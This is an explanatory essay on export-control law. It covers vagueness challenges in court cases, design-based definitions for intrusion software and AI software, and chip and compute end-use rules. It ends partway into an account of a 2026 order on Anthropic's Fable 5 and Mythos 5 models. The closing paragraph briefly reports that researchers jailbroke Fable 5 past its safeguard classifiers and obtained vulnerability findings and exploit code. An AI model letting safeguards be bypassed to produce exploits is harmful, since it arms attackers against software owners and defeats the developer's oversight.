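An exporter who knowingly violates a control list can go to prison, so American courts sometimes have to decide whether the list's wording is clear enough to support a criminal conviction. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, a criminal law can fail if it does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily.

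The Supreme Court has told judges not to apply these tests mechanically. As Woodlock (2003) explained in *United States v. Lachman*, judges can accept looser wording in economic regulation because businesses can be expected to read the rules and can often ask the agency what they mean. They can also accept more vagueness if the penalties are civil or if prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. A law that needs interpretation is not necessarily void, and earlier court decisions can give fair warning, as the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, has noted.

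### A press just under the limit

*Lachman* involved a hot isostatic press, a machine that uses heat and equal pressure from all sides to make materials denser. Carbon composites treated this way can be used in ballistic missiles. In 1988 the Commerce Department's export control list covered presses with a cavity five inches or more across, and "specially designed" components, accessories and controls for them.

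Walter Lachman was the chairman and main owner of an American company, Fiber Materials, and Maurice Subilia was its president. *United States v. Lachman* (Boudin, 2008) describes how the company agreed in 1985 to supply an Indian defence laboratory with an 18-inch press and a control panel. It couldn't get a British licence to send them through its British subsidiary. In January 1987 the parties changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which could be sent from the United States without a licence. On the same day, Subilia signed a letter saying that the panel would have "added capacity" for a larger press later.

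Fiber Materials shipped the small press and the panel in April 1988. The press had two heating zones, but the panel could control five and had a switch for disabling three of them. The company had also arranged for suppliers in Switzerland and England to make a larger press and send it directly to India. In April 1991 its engineers connected the panel to that press.

Like the industrial drives capped at 599 Hz, the 4.9-inch press fell just under a control limit, but here the seller was also helping the customer get the capability that the limit was meant to control. Nobody argued that the foreign-made press needed an American licence. Only the words "specially designed" could cover the panel, so they served as a backstop to the size limit.

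At the trial in March 1995, the defence said the company had designed the panel only for the small press. Prosecutors presented evidence that Subilia had told engineers to base it on a panel for 20-inch presses, and that five heating zones would have ruined the small press's structure. Woodlock, the trial judge, told jurors that the panel was specially designed if controlling a larger press was one of its intended purposes, though not necessarily the only one, and it could do so effectively when shipped. The jury convicted both men and two companies.

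### Why the trial judge acquitted

The lawyers then spent eight years arguing over what the phrase had meant in 1988. The defence obtained minutes that had surfaced in a German trial. They recorded a meeting on 9 April 1975 of COCOM, the West's Cold War export control committee. In a discussion of machines for making turbine blades and jet engines, the American delegation had said that "specially designed" meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". The judge thought the prosecution would fail under that reading, because the panel could also run the small press.

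Several former Commerce officials gave sworn statements that they had also understood the phrase to require exclusive use. One had reportedly said so at an industry seminar in San Diego in March 1988, a month before the shipment. The government first called the 1975 statement a mistake. It later conceded that some licensing officers had used the exclusive reading for some goods, but argued that they had applied it to electronics and a broader one to industrial machinery. But the 1975 discussion had been about industrial machinery. In 1978, the American delegation appears to have given COCOM a broader reading, under which a press could be specially designed for the aircraft industry even if another industry could use it.

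In July 2003 Woodlock set aside the convictions. He now thought several readings of "specially designed" were reasonable, including the one he had given the jury, but that the Commerce Department had never settled on any of them. Even specialists in export control had no shared understanding of the phrase, so he saw no reason to apply the usual tolerance for vague wording in business regulation.

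The judge also worried about arbitrary enforcement. A Commerce official had testified that the term had never been clear and that exporters should ask the department about it. He took this to mean that officials were deciding what the law covered case by case, in confidential rulings. He had done something similar himself when he wrote a definition for the jury years after the export. He called the requirement of a guilty mind "hollow" if nobody could first identify what was forbidden.

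He called the defendants' conduct reprehensible and had "no doubt" that they had exploited the imprecise rules for profit.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

The First Circuit reinstated the convictions in October 2004 in *United States v. Lachman* (Dyk, 2004). The court accepted that dictionaries supported both a broad and an exclusive reading, and chose the broad one because of the export control act's purpose, which was to protect national security without unduly restricting trade. Under an exclusive reading, a company could escape control by deliberately giving a dangerous item a second, permitted use, and the control panel in this case was an example.

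The court therefore held that a device is specially designed for a controlled item if its makers intended it to work with that item and it can do so in practice. A device that could work with the item only in theory is not covered. This test falls between the exclusive use and mere suitability readings, and it relies on evidence of what the designers intended.

Dyk gave little weight to the officials' statements. Exporters could not have relied on the minutes, which weren't public, and the seminar remarks were too informal. Otherwise, people planning to break the law could attend seminars and ask questions there just to create a defence. The missile regime's stricter definition didn't help either, because it dated from 1991 and Commerce had adopted it only for missile items.

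On vagueness, the court reasoned that a lawyer could work out the meaning from the text and purpose of the rules. The defendants were also sophisticated exporters who could have asked Commerce for an advisory opinion about the panel.

I would separate two questions that the minutes raise.

Dyk was right that secret documents could not have misled these exporters. But the documents show that the officials who applied the words disagreed about them, which is good evidence that the words alone didn't settle the meaning. The purpose of the act settles it convincingly for this control panel, because its designers had planned for the larger press. It would help less with a part whose designers had only a vague idea of who might buy it.

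The trial judge refused a new trial. He sentenced both men to three years' probation, part of it in home detention, and fined them and Fiber Materials $250,000 each. The case returned to the First Circuit in 2008, where the defendants argued that the 1975 minutes and similar evidence would have supported a defence of good faith. Under the instructions given to the jury, a sincere mistake about the law was a defence.

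Boudin called the minutes perhaps the defendants' strongest evidence, but found no sign that either man believed the exclusive reading when the panel was shipped. The defence had a former Commerce official ready to support that reading but chose not to call him. Subilia didn't mention any such belief when he testified, and Lachman didn't testify. The court added that jurors could infer that Lachman hadn't asked Commerce for a ruling because he expected the answer to be no. It upheld the convictions almost twenty years after the shipment.

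### Rifle scopes and a hidden classification

Asking the agency whether an item is controlled helps only if the people affected learn the answer. In 2007 Doli Pulungan, an Indonesian citizen, tried to export 100 Leupold rifle scopes from the United States without a licence. The State Department's munitions list covered scopes "manufactured to military specifications". The department had told the manufacturer in 2003 that this model was covered, but hadn't told the public.

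At the trial, a State Department official testified that the scope met the description but wouldn't say what the specifications were. The judge barred the defence from questioning the classification, according to *United States v. Polungan* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 2008), which spells Pulungan's name differently. The court had already rejected a vagueness challenge because prosecutors had to prove that Pulungan knew the export was illegal, and any vagueness would make that harder to prove. The jury convicted him, and he received four years in prison.

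The Seventh Circuit, an appeals court in the Midwest, reversed the conviction. In *United States v. Pulungan*, Easterbrook (2009) compared the classification to "secret law" that an official keeps in a desk drawer until a criminal trial. The government had to prove that the scope met the description and could not rely on an official's word alone.

Pulungan won, however, because the evidence didn't prove that he knew the scope needed a licence. He had lied about the order and planned to route it through Saudi Arabia, but he did this to avoid an arms embargo on Indonesia that had ended in 2005. He had also printed a web page saying that the retailer couldn't export the scope. Easterbrook pointed out that online shops restrict shipping for many reasons, and that Amazon had a similar notice on a chocolate bar.

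### Who decides whether an item is on the list?

Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a business that bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China. Two of their convictions were for June 2006 exports of phase shifters, small chips that adjust the timing of a wave. The munitions list didn't name these chips. It covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for military electronics, except those "in normal commercial use".

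Government departments had disagreed about which rules covered the chips. Commerce classified them as dual-use items in 2002, but a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer in 2003 that they belonged under the State Department's rules. State ruled on one of the two models in December 2007, 18 months after the exports, and certified the other only before the trial. The trial judge told jurors to accept State's decisions.

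In *United States v. Wu*, the First Circuit rejected the claim that the entry was too vague (Lynch, 2013). The court distinguished a rule that is unclear about which facts matter from one whose facts are hard to prove. Here the relevant facts were whether the chips were designed for military use with the listed equipment and whether they were in normal commercial use. Wu and Wei also had fair notice, because suppliers had warned their company about export controls on both models and the two had repeatedly hidden that they were exporting to China.

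The court nevertheless threw out these two convictions. Whether the chips were on the list at the time of export was part of the crime, so the jury had to decide it, rather than an official afterwards. Lynch compared the departments' disagreement to two police officers measuring a shotgun barrel differently. That comparison seems too favorable to the rule, because the officers could measure the barrel again, while the departments had no such simple way to resolve their dispute.

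The same judgment shows how much easier a parameter test is to prosecute. Wu and Wei had also exported signal converters that Commerce's list covered if they were rated to work from −55 °C to 125 °C. The trial judge had given a similar faulty instruction about the converters, but the appeals court upheld the convictions because anyone could compare the manufacturer's published temperature range with the list and neither defendant disputed the figures.

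### The 2013 definition in court

The new definition addressed one of the trial judge's complaints in *Lachman* by giving the term a published general meaning. But to use the release for parts matching those in ordinary products, an exporter has to know what other companies make. A prosecution in Kentucky tested whether this was clear enough.

Quadrant Magnetics, a company in Louisville, faced charges of conspiring to send about 70 technical drawings to a Chinese company without a licence. The Justice Department said the drawings related to equipment for aircraft, submarines, missiles and other military uses. The munitions list didn't name the magnets at issue, so the case depended on whether they were "specially designed".

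The defence argued that the definition was unconstitutionally vague, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Defendants in Criminal Case Argue ITAR Specially Designed Provision Unconstitutionally Vague* (2024). The lawyers said similar magnets had been everywhere for decades, so looking for a commercial equivalent was a "guessing game". They said the government itself would need "an omniscience surpassing even ChatGPT" to know whether one existed.

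Judge David Hale rejected the challenge on 9 July 2024. The legal news site JD Supra reports that he reasoned that companies have fair notice that they need a licence if they can't establish that the exception applies. He also treated the exception as a defence for the accused to raise at trial. According to *Magnets Co. Must Face Export Control Violation Claims* (Smith, 2024), this gave the company the burden of showing that the exception applied.

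This rule is workable, because prosecutors could hardly prove that no equivalent magnet existed in any commercial product. But the exporter bears the risk that an equivalent exists and nobody finds it. The definition is probably clear enough under the reasoning in *Wu*, because it specifies which fact matters, even when that fact is hard to discover.

Later that month the judge dismissed a separate charge because the smuggling law covers only physical items and the company had allegedly emailed the drawings, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Law Banning Export Smuggling Doesn't Cover Emails, Federal Court Says* (2024). Two executives pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud about a week before the company's trial was due to start, the local broadcaster WDRB reported. The case against the company ended in a mistrial in March 2025, according to Magnetics Magazine.

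The company then agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate the arms export rules, and to a separate visa offence. Under the *Quadrant Magnetics LLC Plea Agreement* (2025), filed on 1 December, it would pay $2,332,515.25 and give up nearly all rights to appeal. An appeals court is therefore unlikely to review the vagueness ruling in this case. According to the agreed facts, the magnets had military uses with "no commercial equivalents identified" at the time. An equivalent could still have existed without anyone identifying it, which was the difficulty the defence had complained about.

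### Guilty minds and advance answers

Courts have upheld vague wording in these cases largely because prosecutors had to prove a guilty state of mind. This requirement protects exporters who make honest mistakes, but it also makes the wording most useful against people who leave evidence of what they knew, such as Subilia's letter about "added capacity". A design-based backstop for AI could work similarly against a developer whose files showed that it had stayed under a compute limit while planning to deliver what the limit was meant to control. It would be much harder to enforce without such files.

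Being able to ask the government first helps honest companies more, because they can get an answer before they risk a penalty. But an exporter who asked Commerce about the phase shifters in 2002 would have got a different answer from the one State gave in 2007. The advisory opinions available in *Lachman* were not binding, and the courts could not review a refusal to grant a licence. A reseller may also need the manufacturer's help to get a ruling, or may never learn that the manufacturer already has one.

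Easterbrook suggested that the regulation name the rifle scopes officials had already tested, after the words "including but not limited to". The general description would still cover new models, while buyers and sellers could look up the known ones. The State Department proposed something similar for military electronics in November 2012, with a list of specific parts that appeared to include phase shifters. Once an item is named, prosecutors no longer have to prove what its designers intended.

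## Do design-based definitions work for software and chips?

The control panel in *Lachman* could run five heating zones, but the small press it came with needed only two. Software seldom contains such a clue to its intended use. A thief and an engineer paid to find the weakness first may use the same program to break into a computer. Governments have nevertheless written design tests for hacking tools, image-analysis software, surveillance products and AI chips.

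### Hacking tools and the people who study them

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the tools behind commercial spyware, which the campaign group behind Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) also calls "state trojans". They based the controls on a new term, "intrusion software". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the agreed definition. It covers software "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also do at least one of two things:

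- extract data from the device, or modify data on it;
- change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The definition leaves out debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment.

The members controlled systems, equipment and software "specially designed" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. An advantage of this approach is that a traveller with an infected phone isn't exporting a controlled item. But a company selling a command console had to apply one design test to the console and another to the software it operated.

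The larger difficulty was that many serious attacks work by changing a program's path to run outside instructions, and researchers do the same to prove that a flaw is real. A researcher typically writes a short program that gets past the protections and makes the target do something harmless, such as open the calculator. A spyware company may use the same technique to break in. Just Security wrote that the challenge for governments was to regulate tools like the spyware FinFisher without also regulating information about vulnerabilities or programs that install updates automatically.

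The American proposal of 20 May 2015 made the problem worse. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau stated that the controls would cover "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", as well as penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weak points. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. The bureau admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research.

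Researchers objected that the technology control would cover essential tools such as demonstration exploits and would make it much harder to share information about flaws, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Because the regulations don't cover most published technology, a researcher could probably have posted a flaw without a licence on a public website where attackers could see it, but might have needed one to warn a foreign manufacturer privately first. The bureau also asked companies about "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A security firm might have needed a licence for a conversation between two colleagues in the same office if one of them was a foreign person.

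Privacy International, which wanted governments to act on spyware, also thought the draft lacked clear protections for research. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after receiving many critical comments. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed from the Wassenaar list.

The members kept the controls but amended them in December 2017. Technical experts on vulnerability disclosure had attended the working group's meetings since June 2016, as one of them recounts in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017) sets out two exemptions:

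- Software that installs updates is exempt if it operates only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, and if the result is neither intrusion software nor a tool for it.
- Technology for developing intrusion software is exempt when people use it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records new definitions for both quoted terms. Disclosure means working with the people responsible for fixing the flaw, so selling the details to a spyware company doesn't qualify. The members also replaced "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control". This was sensible because many harmless programs might communicate with intrusion software, including the security product that detects it.

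Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who worked on the rewrite, told CyberScoop that people who work on vulnerability disclosure and incident response would no longer have to worry about needing a licence. The exemptions are less helpful to companies that sell penetration testing products, because they cover updates and technology but not the products themselves.

Both exemptions depend on facts outside the code, namely whether the owner agreed to the update and why somebody shared the technical explanation. The members had started with a design test, and to fix it they added what is largely an end-use test.

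The United States was slow to adopt even the amended version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) revised 50 list entries, but not the two main ones for intrusion software tools. The Commerce Department adopted those controls in 2021. EU member states have licensed these tools for longer, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that they received only 18 applications for intrusion software in 2024. This suggests that the amended controls don't burden thousands of researchers, although it could also mean that some exporters who need a licence don't apply.

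### Four conditions for one kind of AI software

In January 2020 the Commerce Department tried a much narrower wording. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) calls the result the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software. The rule covered software "specially designed" to train one type of model, a deep convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise patterns in images. The network's task had to be analysing geospatial imagery and point clouds automatically. A point cloud is a set of measured positions, such as those from a laser scan of a street.

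Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the software also had to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It has a graphical interface in which the user can identify objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples.
2. It adjusts the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
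3. It trains the network on the examples to detect the object.
4. It finds the object in other imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

An analyst could use such a program to mark a few dozen missile launchers in satellite photographs and then search for others, whichever way they were facing. The bureau said only that the software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justified the control. It did not name a particular threat.

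The law firm Paul Hastings read the rule as taking a "targeted and restrained approach", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (2020). The rule's conditions exclude nearly all AI software. A program for finding tumours in scans doesn't analyse geospatial imagery, and a general programming library usually has no interface for marking houses. The words "specially designed" narrow the rule further, because they could exclude a general labelling tool that happens to handle satellite photographs.

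Akin Gump was less sure that the control was narrow, because the bureau had not defined its key terms. "Geospatial" might mean only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or it might also include laser scans from cars, crop monitoring, rooftop security cameras or even a panoramic phone video with location data. If matching a "rotational pattern" just meant recognising an object from different angles, most image-recognition software might do it.

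The control could also affect a company that never sold anything abroad. Showing the source code to a foreign colleague in the United States on a work visa was a deemed export and required a licence unless the colleague was Canadian. Akin Gump noted that this applied even if the colleague had written the software.

A company could easily have avoided the control by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands or by using a different type of neural network. The maker of a 599 Hz drive gives up some speed to stay below the limit, but removing the graphical interface only makes the program less convenient to use. It can still find missile launchers just as well.

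The Bureau of Industry and Security never fixed the wording, and the control has very probably lapsed. It belonged to a temporary series that Commerce created in 2012 for items missing from the control list. Each entry lasts one year, and the bureau can extend it twice if the government has proposed the same control to a supplier group. The United States proposed this one to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which held no formal meeting in 2020 because of the pandemic and had only limited discussions in 2021. The bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control to 6 January 2023 with the original wording. Keeping it beyond that date would have required a published decision by the under secretary in charge of the bureau.

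The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the geospatial software in January 2025, but with an expiry date of 6 January 2023. The table's amendment history ended in January 2022. Entries can evidently stay in the table long after they expire, since it also listed an epoxy for hiding components from X-rays with an expiry date in November 2016. Unless another entry covers the geospatial software, it now needs a licence only under broader rules such as embargoes and end-use controls.

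### Europe's test for covert surveillance

The EU's 2021 regulation combines a design test with a catch-all control. Article 5 covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". The regulation defines these as dual-use items "specially designed" for watching people covertly. They do this by collecting, extracting, monitoring or analysing data from computer and telecommunications systems.

An item that meets this definition doesn't automatically need a licence. Article 5 gives the exporter and the national authority the same roles as the weapons catch-all in Article 4, but it covers use in internal repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Exporters have to report such uses only for products that meet the design test.

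How far a design-based definition limits export controls depends on how regulators read "specially designed". In 2023, the European Commission's draft guidelines treated an item as specially designed if it was "at least suitable" for covert surveillance. *Recommendations in Response to EU Commission's Public Consultation Guidelines* (2023), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, objected that this lowered the threshold and departed from practice in some member states. It also asked the Commission to state that general-purpose laptops, servers and networking equipment were not covered. The concern was reasonable, because almost any computer is suitable for covert surveillance.

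The final text, the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), moved from a test of suitability to one of main purpose. Covert surveillance "must have been the main purpose of the development and design", although the product may have other uses. But the preceding sentence still describes an item as designed for covert surveillance when its features are "suitable for and objectively enable" it. The guidelines connect the two sentences with "therefore", although a product can be suitable for covert surveillance without that being its main purpose.

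The guidelines also exclude products for purely commercial uses, including billing, marketing and network security. This exclusion is hard to apply to deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as it passes through a network. The regulation's introduction mentions it as a technology of concern when it is specially designed for covert surveillance, but SIPRI notes that it has many legitimate uses in cybersecurity. A firewall company and a surveillance company might sell very similar equipment, so an official would have to look at what each company set out to build and what it told its customers. The guidelines treat marketing an item for covert surveillance as a red flag.

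Facial recognition is harder still. Under the guidelines, a video camera in a public place is not a cyber-surveillance item, but a whole system that combines cameras with AI could be. An integrator might therefore export a covered system made entirely of parts that fall outside the definition. SIPRI questions whether a system that uses visible cameras could ever meet the requirement of covert surveillance. The guidelines partly answer this, since surveillance may count as covert if someone diverts the footage to a purpose that the people in it don't know about. But diverting the footage is the buyer's decision, and an official may learn very little from it about the designer's main purpose.

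The guidelines are more helpful on what it means for an exporter to be "aware", a word that the regulation's weapons catch-all also uses without defining. They say awareness requires positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and that the mere possibility of misuse isn't enough. However, exporters must take steps to learn about the risks.

Companies had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the guidelines include hardly any. In October 2024 SIPRI reported that authorities and exporters had made little use of the new control, probably in part because exporters didn't know how to apply it. The latest figures are consistent with little use. According to the European Commission, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, granted 293 authorisations and refused 13. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that 233 of the applications were for telecommunications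 interception systems, 46 for communications monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. All three categories are on the EU control list, so at most 23 of the 320 applications could have been for unlisted items.

### Chips for data centres

Unlike software, a chip has a speed that anyone can compare with a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) justifies its chip controls by arguing that large AI models could improve weapons design and military planning, and that developing them takes a lot of processing power. But the graphics cards that millions of people buy to play games do much the same arithmetic as AI chips.

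The first American rule, in October 2022, covered chips based on both their processing speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded with versions for China that had a slower connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed criterion. Its main thresholds used total processing performance, which the British list also uses, and "performance density", which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest part of the entry covered any chip with a score of at least 4,800, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second part covered certain chips with lower densities.

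The density threshold was meant to stop buyers from linking many smaller chips to get the same computing power. But modern gaming chips are dense too. A chip that scores 1,900 and measures 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.3, which would have been enough for the entry to cover it. The bureau therefore excluded chips that scored below 4,800 and were not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The entry covered chips that scored 4,800 or more however they were marketed, although gaming chips could qualify for a licence exception.

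Four Nvidia products from that period show how the number and the marketing test can give different answers. The scores are approximate and are based on Nvidia's published speeds.

| Product | Sold for | Score | Covered by the 2023 entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40 | Data centres | 2,900 | Yes |
| RTX 4080 | Gaming | 3,100 | No |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming, in China | 4,700 | No |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,300 | Yes, but a licence exception was possible |

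The entry covered the L40 but not the RTX 4080, although the RTX 4080 had a higher score. The L40 and the RTX 4090 use the same chip design, configured and packaged for different customers. The RTX 4090 was probably the most prominent product that the rule covered but was not aimed at. Nvidia solved the problem for its Chinese customers by making the slightly slower RTX 4090 D.

The marketing test is a reasonable way to keep ordinary gaming cards out of the licensing system. It is weaker against a buyer who installs those cards in a server room. The seller may have designed and marketed them for gaming in good faith, and the wording doesn't cover what the buyer does afterwards. Governments have to use end-use controls to address that later use.

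The marketing test also assumes that the exporter knows how the chip will be marketed. A contract factory makes chips to another company's design and may not know this. The 2025 rule dealt with the problem by presuming that an advanced logic chip met the strictest part of the entry and was designed or marketed for data centres. BIS defines such chips by how they are made, including the "16/14 nanometer node" or below. A company could rebut the presumption in several ways, one of which was for a trusted packaging firm to confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS was therefore using a transistor count as evidence about marketing, although it had added the marketing test to correct a numerical one.

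Officials later used measurements to decide which chips to consider licensing for China. Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), they review applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip is commercially available, scores below 21,000, and has a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

### Narrow wording and the evidence it needs

Adding conditions to a definition reduces overreach quickly. If each of four independent conditions covers half of all harmless image-analysis programs, a rule that requires all four would catch only one harmless program in sixteen. But someone trying to avoid the rule needs to fail only one condition, and will choose the one that is easiest to give up. The conditions in the geospatial control kept most software out, but at least one of them, the graphical interface, had little to do with what made the software dangerous.

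Conditions joined by "or" have the opposite effect. To use the data-centre exclusion, a chip maker must neither design nor market the chip for data centres, so changing the marketing isn't enough if the design files name a data-centre customer. The "or" also makes it easier to catch a product by accident, for example when a sales team advertises a gaming chip to a few server companies.

Drafters can reduce this trade-off by basing the definition on features that a product can't lose without becoming less useful for the purpose that worries them. This is easier for chips, because their speed matters directly to AI training. It is much harder for intrusion software, because a researcher's demonstration and a spyware company's exploit may need exactly the same features.

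When examining a product can't settle whether it meets a design-based definition, officials have to look at design briefs, advertisements, contracts and the owner's consent. Advertisements are the easiest to obtain and the easiest to change. They are most useful as evidence when the seller has to explain the product to a wide market. A data-centre chip needs published specifications and technical support, so its maker can hardly keep its purpose secret. But a spyware company with a handful of government customers can call its product a network security tool on its website and explain what it really does in a private meeting.

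## How have end-use controls been applied to AI?

A design test can't account for what a buyer later does with a chip, so the US government has also used end-use controls on AI since 2022. It first controlled chips, then rented computing power, and in June 2026 it briefly extended the controls to people typing questions into an AI model.

### Chips: a letter first, a rule later

On 26 August 2022 US officials privately notified Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. AMD, its main rival, received a similar notice. The public found out within days, largely because Nvidia had to warn investors that about $400 million of expected sales that quarter were at risk. The first public chip rule followed on 7 October.

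Officials followed the same sequence when they wrote to the chip manufacturer TSMC in late 2024 about AI chips for Chinese customers, then published a rule for all chip factories in January 2025. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), such letters often precede public restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment.

The October 2022 rule also created an end-use control on supercomputers, now in section 744.23 of the regulations. An exporter needs a licence for chips that it knows will go into a supercomputer in China, even if the chips alone would not need one. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations a second) of 64-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. The exporter therefore needs to know what the buyer is building and roughly how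 fast it will be.

In April 2025 officials used a notice to supplement a numerical limit. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, with a performance score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just outside every part of the 2023 list entry. The government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the risk that buyers would put it in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. The notice took effect immediately, and officials didn't have to find a new threshold that covered the H20 without covering harmless chips. But Nvidia lost the sales even though it had followed the published numbers, and within months the government changed its mind and began granting licences.

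### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could avoid these controls by renting chips in another country. The chips stay in the data centre, and the customer receives only the results of the calculation. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations.

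BIS first tried to deal with this through guidance issued on 13 May 2025. It warned that the existing catch-alls could require a licence when a company supplies chips to a foreign data centre and knows that the centre will use them to train AI models on behalf of a Chinese firm for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS added that a foreign company training models that "could support" such uses might go on the Entity List even if it had broken no export rule.

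Under the guidance, a chip seller should anticipate uses several steps after the sale. The seller ships to a data centre, which rents computing power to a developer, who trains a model that an intelligence agency may then use. The control depends on that last use, which may not have been planned when the chips were sold. "Could support" is also very broad for a general-purpose model, because one that translates, summarises and writes code for an insurance company could do the same for an intelligence agency.

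### The November 2026 rule on data centres

On 19 November 2026 BIS replaced much of this guesswork with a test of where the customer is based. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to firms based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A firm counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. Officials judge applications case by case.

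The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because an executive order requires it to. Despite the name, a model doesn't have to be smarter than people for the rule to apply.

Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, summed across the chips. Nvidia's H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 16 bits and full speed, they perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ in ninety days. They would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶, which US officials had earlier used as a threshold for the most advanced models. The limit is thus low enough to affect many customers who are not close to training a frontier model. BIS intended this at least in part, because it was also worried about running advanced models, which can take far fewer chips than training them.

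The rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system, so a provider can't avoid the limit simply by splitting chips between two buildings. But a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies would seem to stay under the limit. That customer could easily run many copies of a finished model, though training one large model across all three would be slower and more awkward.

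Suppose an American company sells 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. If 500 are for a Chinese AI developer, the score is about 7.9 million and this control doesn't apply. If 800 are for that developer, the score is about 12.7 million, and the seller needs a licence if it knows who the chips are for. If the seller doesn't know, and the Japanese company rents the 800 chips to the developer a year later, the Japanese company needs the licence, because the rule also covers a change of use after export.

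The same 800 chips are exempt if the Chinese customer uses them for a "commercial recommender system", the kind of software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption probably spares much ordinary business. However, the customer could also use the chips to train a language model, and a data centre operator can normally see how many chips a customer uses but not what they compute. Ownership is much easier to check, though a customer can hide that too, behind a shell company.

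The rule also affects contracts that were lawful when the parties signed them. Data centres already providing this much computing power to those firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American-owned company that meets certain conditions.

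### The model-weight control that never applied

The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Diffusion Rule had put model weights on the control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the developer had published them.

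A developer could apply this parameter test before starting work, using its own plan for the training run. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. The entry remained in the regulations, unused, for another eighteen months.

A control on model weights would have been of little help in the June 2026 dispute. Such a control stops a developer from sending a copy of the weights abroad, but the US government was worried about what foreign users could get a model to do while the weights stayed on the company's own servers.

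### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, an American AI company, released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was intended for the general public and had extra safeguards, including separate AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests.

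Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

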